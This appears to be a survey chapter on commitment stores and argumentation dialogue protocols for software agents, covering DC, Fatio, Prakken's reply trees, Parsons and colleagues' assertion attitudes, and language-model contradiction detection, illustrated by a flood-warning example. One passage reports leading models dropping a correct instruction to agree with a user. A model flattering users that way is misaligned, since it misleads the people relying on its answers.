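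An agent that asserts nothing can't contradict itself. To expose such silence, Amgoud and colleagues record more than claims. Each agent's store has four parts, which hold its own statements and the requests, questions and challenges that others have put to it. A question stays there until the agent answers it, so everyone can see what the agent has left unanswered. This doesn't help if the agent replies that it doesn't know, because that reply removes the question without adding a claim about the topic.

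Walton and Krabbe (1995) account for what a participant leaves unsaid by dividing a person's commitments into a light side, which everyone can see, and a dark side of veiled commitments, which may be hidden even from the person who holds them. Someone may rely throughout an argument on a principle they have never stated, and good questioning reveals it. In one of Walton's earlier games, if a player denies commitment to a proposition on their dark side, the rules override the denial and move the proposition to the light side.

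Dark-side commitments are hard to use with software agents because somebody has to know what they are. The authority could ask A to deposit its decision rules under seal and open them if A denies something, but this requires the access to A's internals that a public record was supposed to make unnecessary. A weaker version needs no such access. Suppose A never asserted *f*, that there will be a flood, but publicly claimed *g* and *g → f*, which together entail it. If A denies having any commitment on *f*, B can derive one from A's commitment store.

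### Commitments in ordinary language

The rules above assume that agents label their utterances and write their claims in logic. Agents built on language models usually exchange ordinary sentences, so a program first has to work out what each sentence commits its speaker to.

Robinson and colleagues gave this job to a language model in their debates between people and models. It classified each sentence as a claim, concession, retraction or other move, and further calls to the model updated the stores. On a test set of 60 sentences, three models reached macro-F1 scores of only 0.60 to 0.62 (the score reflects both missed and mistaken labels, averaged over the types of move, and 1 is perfect). In many of the errors, the models confused "why" with neutral questions, which is harmless here because neither changes a store. But with both types left out, the best model still scored only about 0.75,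 so it also misread moves that do change a store. The sample is small, but these error rates are too high for a record meant to be binding.

The content of a sentence is also hard to determine. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" commits the speaker to a claim about embroidery and another about its own knowledge. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain a system that splits each turn of a conversation into separate claims and adds them to a store. The store resembles a commitment store but omits factual claims that the system could not support, whereas a speaker remains committed to a claim however poor its support.

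The test of contradiction detection used 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier turn and 250 in which nobody does. When GPT-5 compared claims without seeing the conversation, it caught only 15% of the contradictions. Splitting the sentences into claims had removed their context, so "the brother lives out of town" and "the brother lives in the city" might be about two different brothers. When GPT-5 also had the full conversation, it caught 86% and raised false alarms on about 14% of the dialogues without contradictions. It did slightly better with the conversation alone, catching 87% with 8% false alarms. The list of claims was more useful to weaker models. DeepSeek-V3 found 34% of the contradictions from the conversation alone and 61% when it also had the list.

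Half of the dialogues in this test contained a contradiction, which makes the detectors look more reliable than they would be if contradictions were rarer. If only 20 in every 1,000 dialogues contained one, GPT-5 at its best rates would correctly flag about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 78 others. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct, so an authority that penalised agents based on these flags would mostly punish consistent ones.

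Salla and colleagues rely less on a model's judgement by having a solver do the checking. They gave five models sets of about five related questions about the same facts. For each question, the model had to say whether a statement followed from the facts, contradicted them, or was left unknown by them. A language model translated each answer into logic, and the solver tested whether all the answers could be true together with the facts. An answer of "unknown" added nothing to the store.

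When the models answered each question separately, 44% to 54% of the sets were inconsistent. With checking and repair, this fell to 6% to 12%. Checking alone added about 30% to the running time. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of consistent sets rose from 56% to 94%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 80% to 85%.

The solver's verdict is reliable only if the translation is correct. Annotators judged about 93% of the sampled translations correct, though the sample size is given as 100 cases in the text and 160 in the accompanying table. When a translation failed, the system recorded no commitment, which avoids false accusations but leaves the claim unchecked.

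Neither study measures how often a model contradicts itself in an ongoing conversation. Salla and colleagues' models could not see their previous answers, and Lewis and colleagues chose the proportion of contradictory dialogues themselves. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. *MultiChallenge* (2025) does test ongoing conversations, 50 of them for coherence with earlier answers, and it illustrates how such contradictions can arise without an intention to mislead. In one conversation, the model explains that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. When the user later suggests that the only step left is to choose a book, most of the leading models of the time agree, abandoning a correct instruction because the user seemed to expect agreement.

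In ordinary conversation, speakers also change their minds without announcing it. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) studies users whose later requests conflict with requirements they set earlier and never withdrew. A checker has to decide whether such a request replaces the old requirement or contradicts it, and the wording alone may not show which. Agents that hold one another to their commitments would therefore benefit from marking retractions explicitly, even if everything else they send is free text.

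Commitments can also be lost in long conversations, because many systems shorten the history before passing it to the model. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) gives the example of a travel plan whose readable summary can easily lose the condition that the traveller won't rent a car. A later suggestion to rent one would then not contradict anything in the record. The paper proposes extracting such commitments and preserving them explicitly when the rest of the text is cut.

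### Whether commitments say enough about meaning

Amgoud and colleagues object that the word "commitment" is unclear. If A's assertion commits it to the truth of *f*, this might mean that A can justify *f*, that A can defend *f* against any attack, or that A is sincere. Other authors also define the word differently. Hamblin treats a commitment as a position within the dialogue. Walton and Krabbe treat it as an obligation to follow a course of action, such as defending a claim, and Singh treats it as a public expression of a belief or an intention.

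A protocol can remove much of this ambiguity by listing what a commitment requires. Under van Veenen and Prakken's rules, once A has asserted *f*, it may not contradict *f*, it may not retract *f* while keeping claims that entail it, and it can answer a challenge only with an argument or a retraction. An observer can check whether A follows each rule. The list deliberately omits sincerity because no observer could check it.

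In the language Amgoud and colleagues propose, asserting *p* puts *p* in the public store and also requires the speaker to have an argument for it. This requirement gives an assertion more content, but other agents can't observe whether the speaker meets it until they challenge the speaker and it has to produce the argument.

The objection has more force when commitments concern only the dialogue, because B wants to know about the river, not just what A may say next. McBurney and Parsons reply that agents usually talk to achieve something beyond the conversation, so designers should tie commitments to actions or propositions outside it. An offer in a negotiation, for example, can express a willingness to trade on the stated terms. In the flood network, a warning could commit A to operate its own gates as a flood would require. If B can observe those gates, it can compare what A does with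 what A has said, which comes closer to testing A's belief than comparing A's statements with one another.

The record of an agent's public commitments does not show whether the agent can keep them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies Searle's point that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the act. It examines replies in which language-model agents rely on abilities that their deployment doesn't give them. Suppose agent A promises agent B hourly readings but can send a message only after someone writes to it. The promise enters A's commitment store like any other and contradicts nothing there. B will discover the problem when the first reading fails to arrive, unless it has already asked A how it intends to send them.

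## Protocols that oblige a speaker to justify a claim

Agent A's commitment store shows that A has forecast a flood, but it need not show why. If A never volunteers a reason, its record can stay consistent while agent B cannot tell whether the forecast came from a working gauge or a typing error. Supporters of the third view hold that when A asserts that the river will overtop its bank, it also takes on a dialectical obligation, which is a duty to give its reasons if another participant asks for them.

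*Locutions for Argumentation in Agent Interaction Protocols* (McBurney and Parsons, 2004) takes the obligation to justify claims partly from Jürgen Habermas's philosophy of communicative action. Habermas argued that anyone who makes a claim implicitly offers to support it with reasons if a listener disputes it. FIPA's agent communication language had no locutions for giving or requesting reasons, so McBurney and Parsons proposed some.

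Reasons help B because they connect A's claim with things B already knows. B's maintenance data don't cover tonight's river level, so B can't use them to test a forecast given without reasons. Once A mentions the gauge, B can see that the data are relevant. Attaching reasons to every message would be wasteful, since most listeners will not doubt most claims.

A protocol that obliges a speaker to justify a claim has to specify who may ask for reasons and how often, what counts as an answer, and whether the agent that asks has any obligation in return. It also has to specify what happens when the speaker has no answer.

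### A version of DC for software agents

The protocol that Amgoud and colleagues published in 2000 adapts Mackenzie's game DC for two software agents. Each agent has a private knowledge base and a commitment store. The protocol has four locutions, two of which can take either a single claim *p* or a set *S* of premises.

| Locution | Permitted replies | Added to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
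| Assert *p* | Accept *p*, assert *¬p*, or challenge *p* | *p* |
| Assert *S* | Accept *S*, or deny or challenge any member of *S* | Every member of *S* |
| Accept *p* or *S* | Any locution | *p*, or every member of *S* |
| Challenge *p* | Assert a set *S* that supports *p* | Nothing |
| Question *p* | Assert *p*, assert *¬p*, or ask another question | Nothing |

In this protocol, an agent uses a question to ask whether *p* is true, so it can demand reasons only by making a challenge. Agents also need an acceptable argument for anything they assert or accept. Amgoud and colleagues suggest that an agent might choose its smallest argument, because each extra premise is something else the other agent can attack.

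The flood dispute shows how the rules work. As before, *f* is the flood forecast, *g* is the claim that the gauge reads high, and *s* is the claim that the gauge has been stuck since noon. A asserts *f*, B challenges it, and A supports it by asserting *g* and *g → f*. B then asserts *¬g*, A challenges it, and B supports it by asserting *s* and *s → ¬g*. If both agents rank maintenance data above the gauge's display, A should now accept B's premises.

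A's store then contains *f*, *g*, *g → f*, *s* and *s → ¬g*. These cannot all be true, because the last two imply *¬g*. A gave its reasons when B asked and accepted better evidence when it heard it, but its store is still contradictory because Amgoud and colleagues left out DC's retraction rules, which they had not found useful.

They also left out DC's record of challenges. DC's restriction on question-begging answers depends on that record to identify the claims under challenge. In the 2000 protocol, neither store records a challenge, and *f* counts as an argument for itself. If nothing defeats that argument, A can answer a challenge to *f* with {*f*}, B can challenge *f* again, and the exchange can repeat forever.

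Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that their rules allow endless challenges to the same proposition. They assume that agents will keep to the point and stop when the dialogue is no longer useful. In practice, they expect the agents to belong to an electronic institution, which commits its members to certain rules of behaviour.

### Fatio and its store of obligations

Fatio, a protocol McBurney and Parsons proposed in 2004, adds five locutions to FIPA's 22: *assert*, *question*, *challenge*, *justify* and *retract*. It allows any number of participants, and speakers address the whole group. Each agent has a dialectical obligations store, which lists what the agent must be ready to justify.

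*Implementing the Fatio Protocol for Multi-Agent Argumentation in LogiKEy* (Pasetto and Benzmüller, 2024) sets out the effects of each locution. Here, *f*+ denotes a duty to support *f* on demand, and *f*− denotes a duty to explain one's refusal to assert *f*. For a set of premises Φ, Φ+ and Φ− denote the same duties for the argument built from those premises.

- An agent that asserts *f* adds *f*+ to its own store.
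- An agent that questions *f* adds nothing.
- An agent that challenges *f* adds *f*− to its own store.
- An agent that justifies *f* with premises Φ adds Φ+, so it must also be ready to support its reasons.
- An agent that retracts *f* removes *f*+, or *f*− if it had doubted *f*.

Six combination rules govern the order of these moves. Under the main ones, an agent can make an assertion at any time, and the others can question or challenge it at any time afterwards. They can also question or challenge an argument that an agent gives as a justification. After a question or challenge, the agent that made the assertion must immediately reply with a justification. The locutions also have their own conditions. For example, an agent can't assert *f* again while it still has the obligation *f*+, and it can offer a justification only if someone has asked for one.

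Read strictly, the rule about immediate replies prevents A from answering a question by withdrawing its claim. This is a mistake, because withdrawal is often the best answer. If B's question leads A to find that its forecast rests only on a typing error, A should be able to retract the forecast at once, as in DC.

The rules treat a challenge differently from a question because a challenge also conveys the speaker's own view. In Fatio, an agent that challenges *f* wants the others to believe that it does not believe *f*. Suppose the agent responsible for road closures hears B challenge the flood forecast and decides to keep the river road open. It has relied on B's doubt much as it might have relied on A's forecast, so it is reasonable to let others ask B for its reasons too. A question conveys no such doubt, since B may fully believe A and want the reasons only for its own log.

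This duty may discourage agents from spreading doubts they cannot support, but B can easily avoid it by questioning *f* instead. A must then give exactly the same justification, and B takes on no such duty. An agent whose only goal is to get information or waste A's time therefore has no reason to use a challenge.

The definition of the duty is also slightly unclear. It requires "a justification for not asserting" the claim, for example an argument against it. B can show that A's gauge is stuck, which is a good reason not to assert *f*, but B has no argument that the river will stay within its banks. If the challenger needs an argument for *¬f*, B cannot safely challenge *f*. B can avoid this problem by first questioning *f* and then challenging the argument A gives, since B has evidence against one of its premises.

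Fatio requires less sincerity than FIPA's *inform*. An agent that asserts *f* need not believe *f*, but it must want the others to think it does, a condition that a liar also meets. The other agents still cannot observe this desire, but they can track which agents must justify which claims.

### The flood dispute in Fatio

Let Φ be A's original argument from *g* and *g → f*. Let Ψ be A's further evidence that the display read high at five o'clock and that past records support the rule linking high readings to floods. Let Σ be B's argument from *s* and *s → ¬g*.

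| | Move | A's obligations | B's obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asserts *f* | *f*+ | None |
| 2 | B questions *f* | *f*+ | None |
| 3 | A justifies *f* with Φ | *f*+, Φ+ | None |
| 4 | B challenges Φ | *f*+, Φ+ | Φ− |
| 5 | A justifies Φ with Ψ | *f*+, Φ+, Ψ+ | Φ− |
| 6 | A questions B's doubt about Φ | *f*+, Φ+, Ψ+ | Φ− |
| 7 | B justifies its doubt with Σ | *f*+, Φ+, Ψ+ | Φ−, Σ+ |
| 8 | A retracts Φ | *f*+, Ψ+ | Φ−, Σ+ |
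| 9 | A retracts *f* | Ψ+ | Φ−, Σ+ |

A must still support *f* after its answer at move 3. Another monitor that joins later can ask why there will be a flood, and can also ask about Φ. Each answer therefore gives A more claims to defend, and A can reduce their number only by retracting a claim.

Moves 6 and 7 depend on the duty B took on with its challenge. Had B questioned Φ at move 4 instead, A would have had no right to demand B's reasons, and B might never have mentioned the stuck gauge. But the formal rules, as Pasetto and Benzmüller restate them, do not quite allow these two moves. The preconditions for *question* and *justify* mention only duties to support something, while B has a duty to explain a doubt. A programmer would have to extend both conditions to match the protocol's description of a challenge.

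Fatio does not require A to make the last two retractions. After move 7 both agents have given reasons, and A decides how to weigh them, because Fatio does not specify agents' decision procedures and its stores record only who owes reasons, not who has the better case. A could also stop after move 8, when it has withdrawn its only argument for a flood but still forecasts one. It would then need a new argument if anyone asked for one. Stopping there might be sensible if A expects a reading from another gauge within minutes.

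A keeps the obligation Ψ+ at the end, which is reasonable because A did receive a high reading at five o'clock. B still has to explain its doubt about an argument that nobody now defends, unless it also retracts that doubt.

### Prakken's reply tree

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) presents a framework that determines which participant is ahead. A proponent defends a claim and an opponent disputes it. Each move after the first must reply to one earlier move by the other participant, though not necessarily the latest. A reply either attacks the earlier move or surrenders to it.

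| Earlier move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | Why *p*? | Concede *p* |
| Why *p*? | An argument for *p* | Retract *p* |
| *p* since *S* (an argument) | Why *q*?, for any premise *q* in *S*, or an argument that defeats this one | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede or retract | None | None |

The rules forbid participants from giving the same reply to the same move twice or taking back a surrender. In the most liberal version, either side may speak at any time after the first two moves.

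Because every reply has one target, the moves form a tree with the first claim at its root. Prakken gives each attacking move a status, and he counts the opening claim as an attacking move. A move is *in* if the other side has surrendered to it or if all the attacking replies to it are *out*, and it is *out* otherwise. A move that nobody has attacked is therefore *in*. The proponent is currently winning if the first claim is *in*; otherwise the opponent is.

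Prakken illustrates this with an argument about a car. Paul claims that his car is safe, Olga asks why, and Paul answers that it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. When Paul objects that newspapers are unreliable about technology, Olga does not answer this and argues instead that the car's top speed is very high. She is now winning because, although her newspaper argument is *out*, Paul has not answered her argument about speed, and one undefeated objection is enough to put his airbag argument *out*.

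### The winner of the flood dispute

Under Prakken's rules, B can challenge the single premise *g* instead of A's whole argument. There is no equivalent of A's question about B's doubt, because the only replies to "why?" are an argument and a retraction. B therefore has to volunteer the information about the stuck gauge. The first six moves are:

- A1: claim *f*
- B2, replying to A1: why *f*?
- A3, replying to B2: *f* since *g* and *g → f*
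- B4, replying to A3: why *g*?
- A5, replying to B4: *g* since the display read high at five o'clock
- B6, replying to A3: *¬g* since *s* and *s → ¬g*

We find the winner by starting with the moves that have no replies and working back to the first claim. Nobody has replied to A5 or B6, so both are *in*. A5 puts B4 *out*, so A has met the demand for a reason for *g*. But B6 also attacks A3, and because B6 is *in*, A3 is *out*. With A's only argument *out*, B2 is *in*. That puts A1 *out*, so B is winning.

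Now suppose A receives the report that a technician freed the gauge at six, which is the proposition *t* from the earlier example. A replies to B6:

- A7: *¬s* since *t* and *t → ¬s*

B then replies to A7:

- B8: why *t*?

The table shows how the statuses change.

| Move | After B6 | After A7 | After B8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: claim *f* | Out | In | Out |
| B2: why *f*? | In | Out | In |
| A3: *f* since *g*, *g → f* | Out | In | Out |
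| B4: why *g*? | Out | Out | Out |
| A5: *g* since the display read high | In | In | In |
| B6: *¬g* since *s*, *s → ¬g* | In | Out | In |
| A7: *¬s* since *t*, *t → ¬s* | – | In | Out |
| B8: why *t*? | – | – | In |
| Current winner | B | A | B |

If B had conceded *¬s* instead of asking about *t*, A7 would have stayed *in* permanently, because a participant cannot revoke a surrender. A would still have been winning.

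The result depends on the participants noticing every argument available to them. After A7 the tree shows A ahead. But A has said that its high reading dates from five o'clock and that a technician freed the gauge only at six, which suggests that the gauge was still stuck when A took the reading. B could use this to make another attack on *g*, but if B misses the connection, the tree will still show A as the winner. Prakken acknowledges this difficulty, and his results linking the winner to the underlying logic assume that both sides have made all the relevant arguments their stated premises allow.

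### Endless questions and obstruction

B can ask "why?" about A's reasons, then about the reasons for those, and so on. Philosophers have known since antiquity that such a series must continue forever, return to something already said, or stop at a claim with no further support. A program with a finite knowledge base eventually runs out of new reasons, so if the protocol also bans circular arguments, every line of questioning ends at a premise that A cannot support, such as "the display read high at five o'clock".

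If A must retract any premise it can't support, a persistent questioner can defeat almost every claim, but if A may cite the premise as its own support, the agent with the mistyped belief can defend its claim in the same way. One compromise would be to agree in advance on some sources whose reports need no further support, such as gauges that the flood authority has certified. B could still present evidence that a certified gauge was stuck, but just asking "why?" would not put A's reading in doubt.

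An agent can also use questions to obstruct. Suppose B's operator owns the farmland below the sluice and does not want it flooded. B can prevent the flooding without refuting A's forecast by questioning A until it is too late to open the sluice. Fatio's rule allows B to question *f* at any time after A asserts it, as often as B likes. Since A must justify *f* immediately each time, B can take up as much of A's time as it wants.

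Prakken's rule against identical replies prevents simple repetition, but B can still challenge the premises of each new argument. If A supports the technician's report with a work log, B can ask why the log is reliable, and this is a legal move because it attacks a new argument. Prakken describes such a participant as "filibustering" and does not think requiring participants to concede or retract would stop this.

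A stricter protocol can shorten the exchange. Prakken describes versions in which participants make one move at a time, must answer the previous move, and may reply to each move only once. He thinks such rules may suit settings with little time or few resources. But they would have stopped Olga from raising the car's top speed after her first objection failed. In the flood dispute, "why *g*?" would have been B's only permitted reply to A3. B could still have used its evidence against A5, which also concludes *g*, but the rules would have barred a second objection to A3 on other grounds. That restriction may be acceptable with an hour left before the sluice must open.

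### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses if the matter remains unsettled. Prakken describes a burden to attack, under which the participant who is losing must make another attack or remain the loser. If A claims *f* and B says nothing, A is winning. When B asks "why *f*?", A is losing until it gives an argument, and then B has to respond.

The exchange requires more of A than of B. A needs an argument to regain the lead, while B can take it back by asking "why?" about one of the premises, without ever having to show that the question was reasonable. Fatio reduces this imbalance by making a challenger defend its doubt, but only if another agent asks it to, and an agent that only asks questions has no such duty.

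A protocol can also require the doubter to speak first. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, the 2025 protocol for expert agents, does this by counting silence as agreement, which saves many messages when the experts mostly agree. But it could be risky in the flood network, where an agent that lost its connection would appear to agree with every forecast.

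None of these rules depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Under Prakken's rules, B wins if its question about the technician's report is still unanswered at the deadline. But B may still have good reason to open the sluice based on a forecast that A has only partly defended, because keeping it shut risks a town rather than just farmland.

### How the dialogue ends

The protocol of Amgoud and colleagues has no rule for ending a dialogue and depends on the agents to recognise when to stop. Fatio has no locutions for opening or closing a dialogue, because it is meant to complement FIPA's language. McBurney and Parsons suggest that designers take these from another protocol. Designers could not simply end the dialogue when no obligations remain, because an agent is obliged to support a claim until it retracts it, so every agent would first have to retract all its claims.

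Philosophers usually say that a persuasion dialogue ends when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. Prakken's formal definition says that it ends when nobody has a legal move. Ideally the two conditions would coincide, but real participants can consult databases, ask third parties or take new measurements, so they seldom run out of things to say. Prakken therefore expects many dialogues to end by agreement or by an outside decision, and he designed the running verdict for such cases.

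In the flood network, the outside decision could be a deadline set by when the sluice needs to open. B would check the status of A's claim then. This guarantees an answer, but it favors a challenger who sends "why?" seconds before the deadline, when A has no time to reply. The designer could prevent this by closing the dialogue to new challenges a few minutes earlier and giving A the remaining time to reply.

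### Protocols in use

*Some Protocols of Peter McBurney* lists two 2010 papers in which Kodeswaran and colleagues use Fatio to identify and resolve conflicts between internet routing policies. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which destinations they can reach. Each network has its own policy about which routes to use and which to offer to others. Fatio seems suited to resolving these conflicts, since no single operator can impose its policy on the rest.

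Pasetto and Benzmüller encoded Fatio in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Their version checks whether each utterance in a list satisfies its preconditions, given what came before. While building it, they found places where the original definitions were unclear or unworkable. One condition requires A to have already given a justification at the moment B finishes questioning A, which is impossible. They removed this condition and proposed leaving A's reply to the rules about the order of moves.

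Another problem concerns what B must want when it asks a question. B might want A to give some justification, no matter which, or it might want A to give a particular one. The software confirmed that the second condition implies the first but not the reverse. Pasetto and Benzmüller kept the first, weaker condition, which follows the original text and makes more sense because B doesn't yet know A's reasons.

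Pasetto and Benzmüller also had to separate what an agent says from what its statement means. The formulas *p → p* and "not false" are logically equivalent, so a system that recorded only their meaning could not distinguish which of the two an agent had asserted. So far they have run only a few small dialogues. The nested beliefs and desires in Fatio's definitions produced formulas that slowed the theorem provers and were hard for people to read.

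*Towards Practical Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Panisson, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2015) adds similar locutions to Jason, a platform for programming agents in AgentSpeak. When an agent hears an assertion, it stores the content, labelled with the speaker and the dialogue, and deletes it if the speaker later retracts the assertion. Agents can also open a dialogue and invite others to join, but only the agent that opened a dialogue may close it. The framework has supported a prototype healthcare application.

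Its version of a challenge is stronger than Fatio's. An agent that challenges *p* adds *¬p* to its own commitment store, and the software announces *¬p* to the other participants. If B challenged the flood forecast because of the stuck gauge, it would be committed to the claim that the river will not flood, for which it has no evidence. Under these rules B should question the forecast instead, even though it has a good reason to doubt it.

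Panisson and colleagues' protocol imposes a weaker duty to answer than Fatio does. Each agent has a function called "care to justify", which determines whether it replies to a question or challenge. They included this function to respect the agents' autonomy, but it means that an agent with the right to ask may still get no answer.

Panisson and colleagues also sketch a proof that dialogues in their system always end. If the agents' combined knowledge supports a conclusion about the original claim, they agree on it, and if that knowledge is contradictory, they end in disagreement. The proof assumes that no agent learns anything from outside during the dialogue, so it would not cover a flood dispute in which the technician's report arrives halfway through. It also assumes that agents assert only what they believe and can derive, withdraw claims that new information undermines, and always justify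 their claims when asked, so it does not cover an agent that uses its freedom not to answer.

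## What an agent must be able to argue before it asserts or accepts

A protocol can make agent A answer a challenge, but A still has to decide whether its reasons are good enough to assert the claim, and agent B has to decide whether they are good enough to accept it. The 2000 protocol of Amgoud and colleagues required an acceptable argument for both decisions. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, offered three standards for each decision and worked out how the choice affects the computation a dialogue requires and the claims agents end up accepting.

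### The six standards

Each agent judges arguments using its own private knowledge base and everything in the other agent's commitment store. A speaker can have one of three assertion attitudes:

- A confident agent may assert *p* if it has an argument for *p*.
- A careful agent may assert *p* if it has an argument for *p* and no stronger argument for *¬p*.
- A thoughtful agent may assert *p* if it has an acceptable argument for *p*.

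The three acceptance attitudes apply the same tests to a claim the other agent has asserted. A credulous agent needs an argument for the claim, a cautious agent must also have no stronger argument against it, and a skeptical agent needs an acceptable argument for it.

The definitions changed between papers. *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002) had no careful agents. In *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003), a careful agent can assert *p* if it has no stronger argument for *¬p*. Read literally, that would let an agent that knows nothing assert anything, so the version above is better.

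To compare the strength of arguments, each agent sorts its premises into layers, with the most trusted in layer 1. An argument is only as strong as its least trusted premise. One argument's attack on another fails if the target is strictly stronger. Both agents must agree on the ranking, which stays fixed throughout the dialogue.

The treatment of ties is unclear. The longer 2003 paper defines "stronger" to include equal strength, but some of its proofs require one argument to be strictly stronger. Parsons and McBurney (2002), in *Argumentation-based dialogues for agent co-ordination*, always require one to be strictly stronger. If the arguments for and against *p* are equally strong, a cautious hearer may accept *p* under the strict definition but not under the definition that includes equal strength.

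### Three speakers with the same data

Suppose that A, like B, has the maintenance data showing that the gauge has been stuck since noon. As before, *f* is the flood forecast, *g* the claim that the gauge registers a high level, and *s* the claim that it is stuck. Let *a* be the claim that the river is usually low at this time of year. A ranks its premises as follows:

| Layer | Premises |
|---|---|
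| 1 (most trusted) | *s*, *s → ¬g*, *g → f* |
| 2 | *g* |
| 3 (least trusted) | *a*, *a → ¬f* |

From these A can build three main arguments:

- Flood: *f*, from *g* and *g → f*. Its weakest premise is in layer 2.
- Stuck: *¬g*, from *s* and *s → ¬g*. Both premises are in layer 1.
- Season: *¬f*, from *a* and *a → ¬f*. Both premises are in layer 3.

A has an argument for *f* and another for *¬f*, so if it is confident, the protocol lets it assert either.

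If A is careful, it compares Flood with Season. Flood is stronger, so A may assert *f* but not *¬f*. Stuck doesn't affect this comparison because it is about the gauge, not about whether the river will overtop.

If A is thoughtful, it must also consider Stuck, which attacks Flood's premise *g* and is stronger than Flood. A's only arguments against Stuck rely on *g*, so they are too weak to defeat it. Flood is therefore not acceptable, and A may not assert *f*. But A may assert *¬f*, because every argument against Season also relies on *g* and is defeated by Stuck.

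So, from the same data, a careful agent would forecast a flood and a thoughtful agent would forecast none. Parsons and colleagues prove that each standard permits some claims that the other forbids. A confident agent may assert all of these claims.

Neither forecast is very satisfactory, because the careful agent relies on a gauge it has good reason to think is stuck and the thoughtful agent relies on its least trusted data. A stricter standard would let an agent assert a claim only if its argument for the claim is strictly stronger than every argument that attacks that argument. Parsons and colleagues call an agent "sure" of such a claim. Here A is sure of *¬g* but of neither forecast, so it would report the faulty gauge and say nothing about the river. This may well be the most useful of the three reports for an agent deciding whether to open a sluice.

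### How the hearer responds

Suppose A is confident and asserts *f*. B has the maintenance data in layer 1 but no seasonal data. When B asks for A's reasons, A gives *g* and *g → f*.

A credulous B accepts the forecast because there is now an argument for it. B would do so even if it had a much stronger argument that the river would not overtop. A cautious B may also accept the forecast, even though it knows that the gauge is stuck, because it has no argument for *¬f*.

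A skeptical B does not accept the forecast, because Stuck defeats A's argument. In an information-seeking dialogue, B accepts the rule *g → f* but challenges *g*. A can only reply with *g* itself, which B still cannot accept. B can then only repeat the challenge, and the protocol ends the dialogue when an agent repeats itself, so A never learns why B refused. Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, in *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, add a *reject* locution, which makes the refusal explicit but doesn't give the reason.

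These responses depend on B leaving *f* out of the premises when it judges the forecast, which the formal definitions do not require. Once A asserts *f*, *f* is in A's commitment store, so B may use it as a premise, and *f* is then an argument for itself. Nothing B knows attacks *f* directly, so even a skeptical B could accept the forecast before hearing any reasons. Prakken gives the simplest case, in which one agent believes only *p* and the other believes nothing. The second agent must concede *p* at once, whatever its acceptance attitude.

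Parsons and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since they expect a skeptical agent to challenge a claim before judging it. A designer could fix the problem by having B ask for reasons first and then ignore the claim itself when evaluating those reasons.

### Why the dialogues end

Parsons and colleagues give protocols for information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion, all based on asserting a claim, challenging it and then examining each premise. They prove that every dialogue under these protocols ends, whatever attitudes the agents have.

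The basic argument is that the agents have a finite number of possible messages and may not repeat any. On its own this gives a very weak limit, because an agent can assert any set of its premises at once. An agent with 20 premises has more than a million such sets. But the protocols do not let an agent work through all of them, and following their steps gives much lower limits:

| Dialogue | In the worst case, the number of messages is proportional to |
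|---|---|
| Information-seeking | The number of premises in the answering agent's knowledge base |
| Inquiry | The number of premises in the two knowledge bases combined |
| Persuasion | The number of premises in the larger knowledge base |

The results assume that agents take their messages from finite knowledge bases and that the dialogue ends as soon as an agent repeats itself. The protocol also needs a suitable definition of repetition, because A could assert *g*, then "*g* and *g*", and so on, without ever repeating itself exactly. This matters especially for agents that use ordinary language, where a claim can be reworded in many ways.

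Like Panisson and colleagues' proof, these results assume that no new information arrives during the dialogue. A real monitor constantly gets new gauge readings, and each one gives it something new to assert.

The proofs also do not guarantee that the agents reach an answer they could have found. In an inquiry, suppose A knows that a blocked culvert would cause a flood and that a jammed sluice would too, and B knows that the sluice is jammed. Together they could conclude that there will be a flood. But if A mentions the culvert first, B has nothing to add and the inquiry ends. Parsons and colleagues describe a second protocol in which A can offer both rules at once and an agent with nothing to add can pass. A and B can then reach the conclusion, but agents can still miss a proof if the one with the crucial premise doesn't get to state it at the right moment.

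Persuasion is also limited. If B begins with an argument for *¬p*, A can persuade B only by offering premises that rank above B's argument. A cannot ask for B's reasons and then dispute them one by one. Prakken tests the persuasion protocol on his example of Paul and Olga's dispute over whether a car is safe. When Olga is confident, she has to assert that the car is not safe, and only she can develop an argument. When she is thoughtful, she can only challenge Paul's claim, so only Paul can develop one. Prakken concludes that it is hard, perhaps impossible, for the two sides to exchange arguments for and against the same claim.

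### The cost of deciding what to say

The limits on length apply to the number of messages, not the computing time each one takes. Before it speaks, A has to search its knowledge base for arguments, which can take far longer than the exchange itself.

Parsons and colleagues measure the difficulty using complexity classes, which group problems by how hard they are in the worst case. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes", and in co-NP if a program can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "no". Satisfiability, the problem behind the consistency check on commitment stores, is in NP because a program can quickly check an assignment of truth values. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete".

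To find an argument for *p*, A must choose a consistent set of premises and show that *p* is true under every assignment that makes those premises true. This puts the problem in a harder class called Σ₂ᵖ. Even with a solver that settled every satisfiability problem instantly, A would still have to search through sets of premises, and nobody knows a way to do this that is always fast. With 40 premises, there are about a trillion sets. The class Π₂ᵖ contains the same problems with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

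| What the agent has to establish | Complexity | Attitudes that need it |
|---|---|---|
| There is an argument for *p* | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | All |
| A given argument has an attacker | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Thoughtful and skeptical |
| A given argument has no attacker | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Thoughtful and skeptical |

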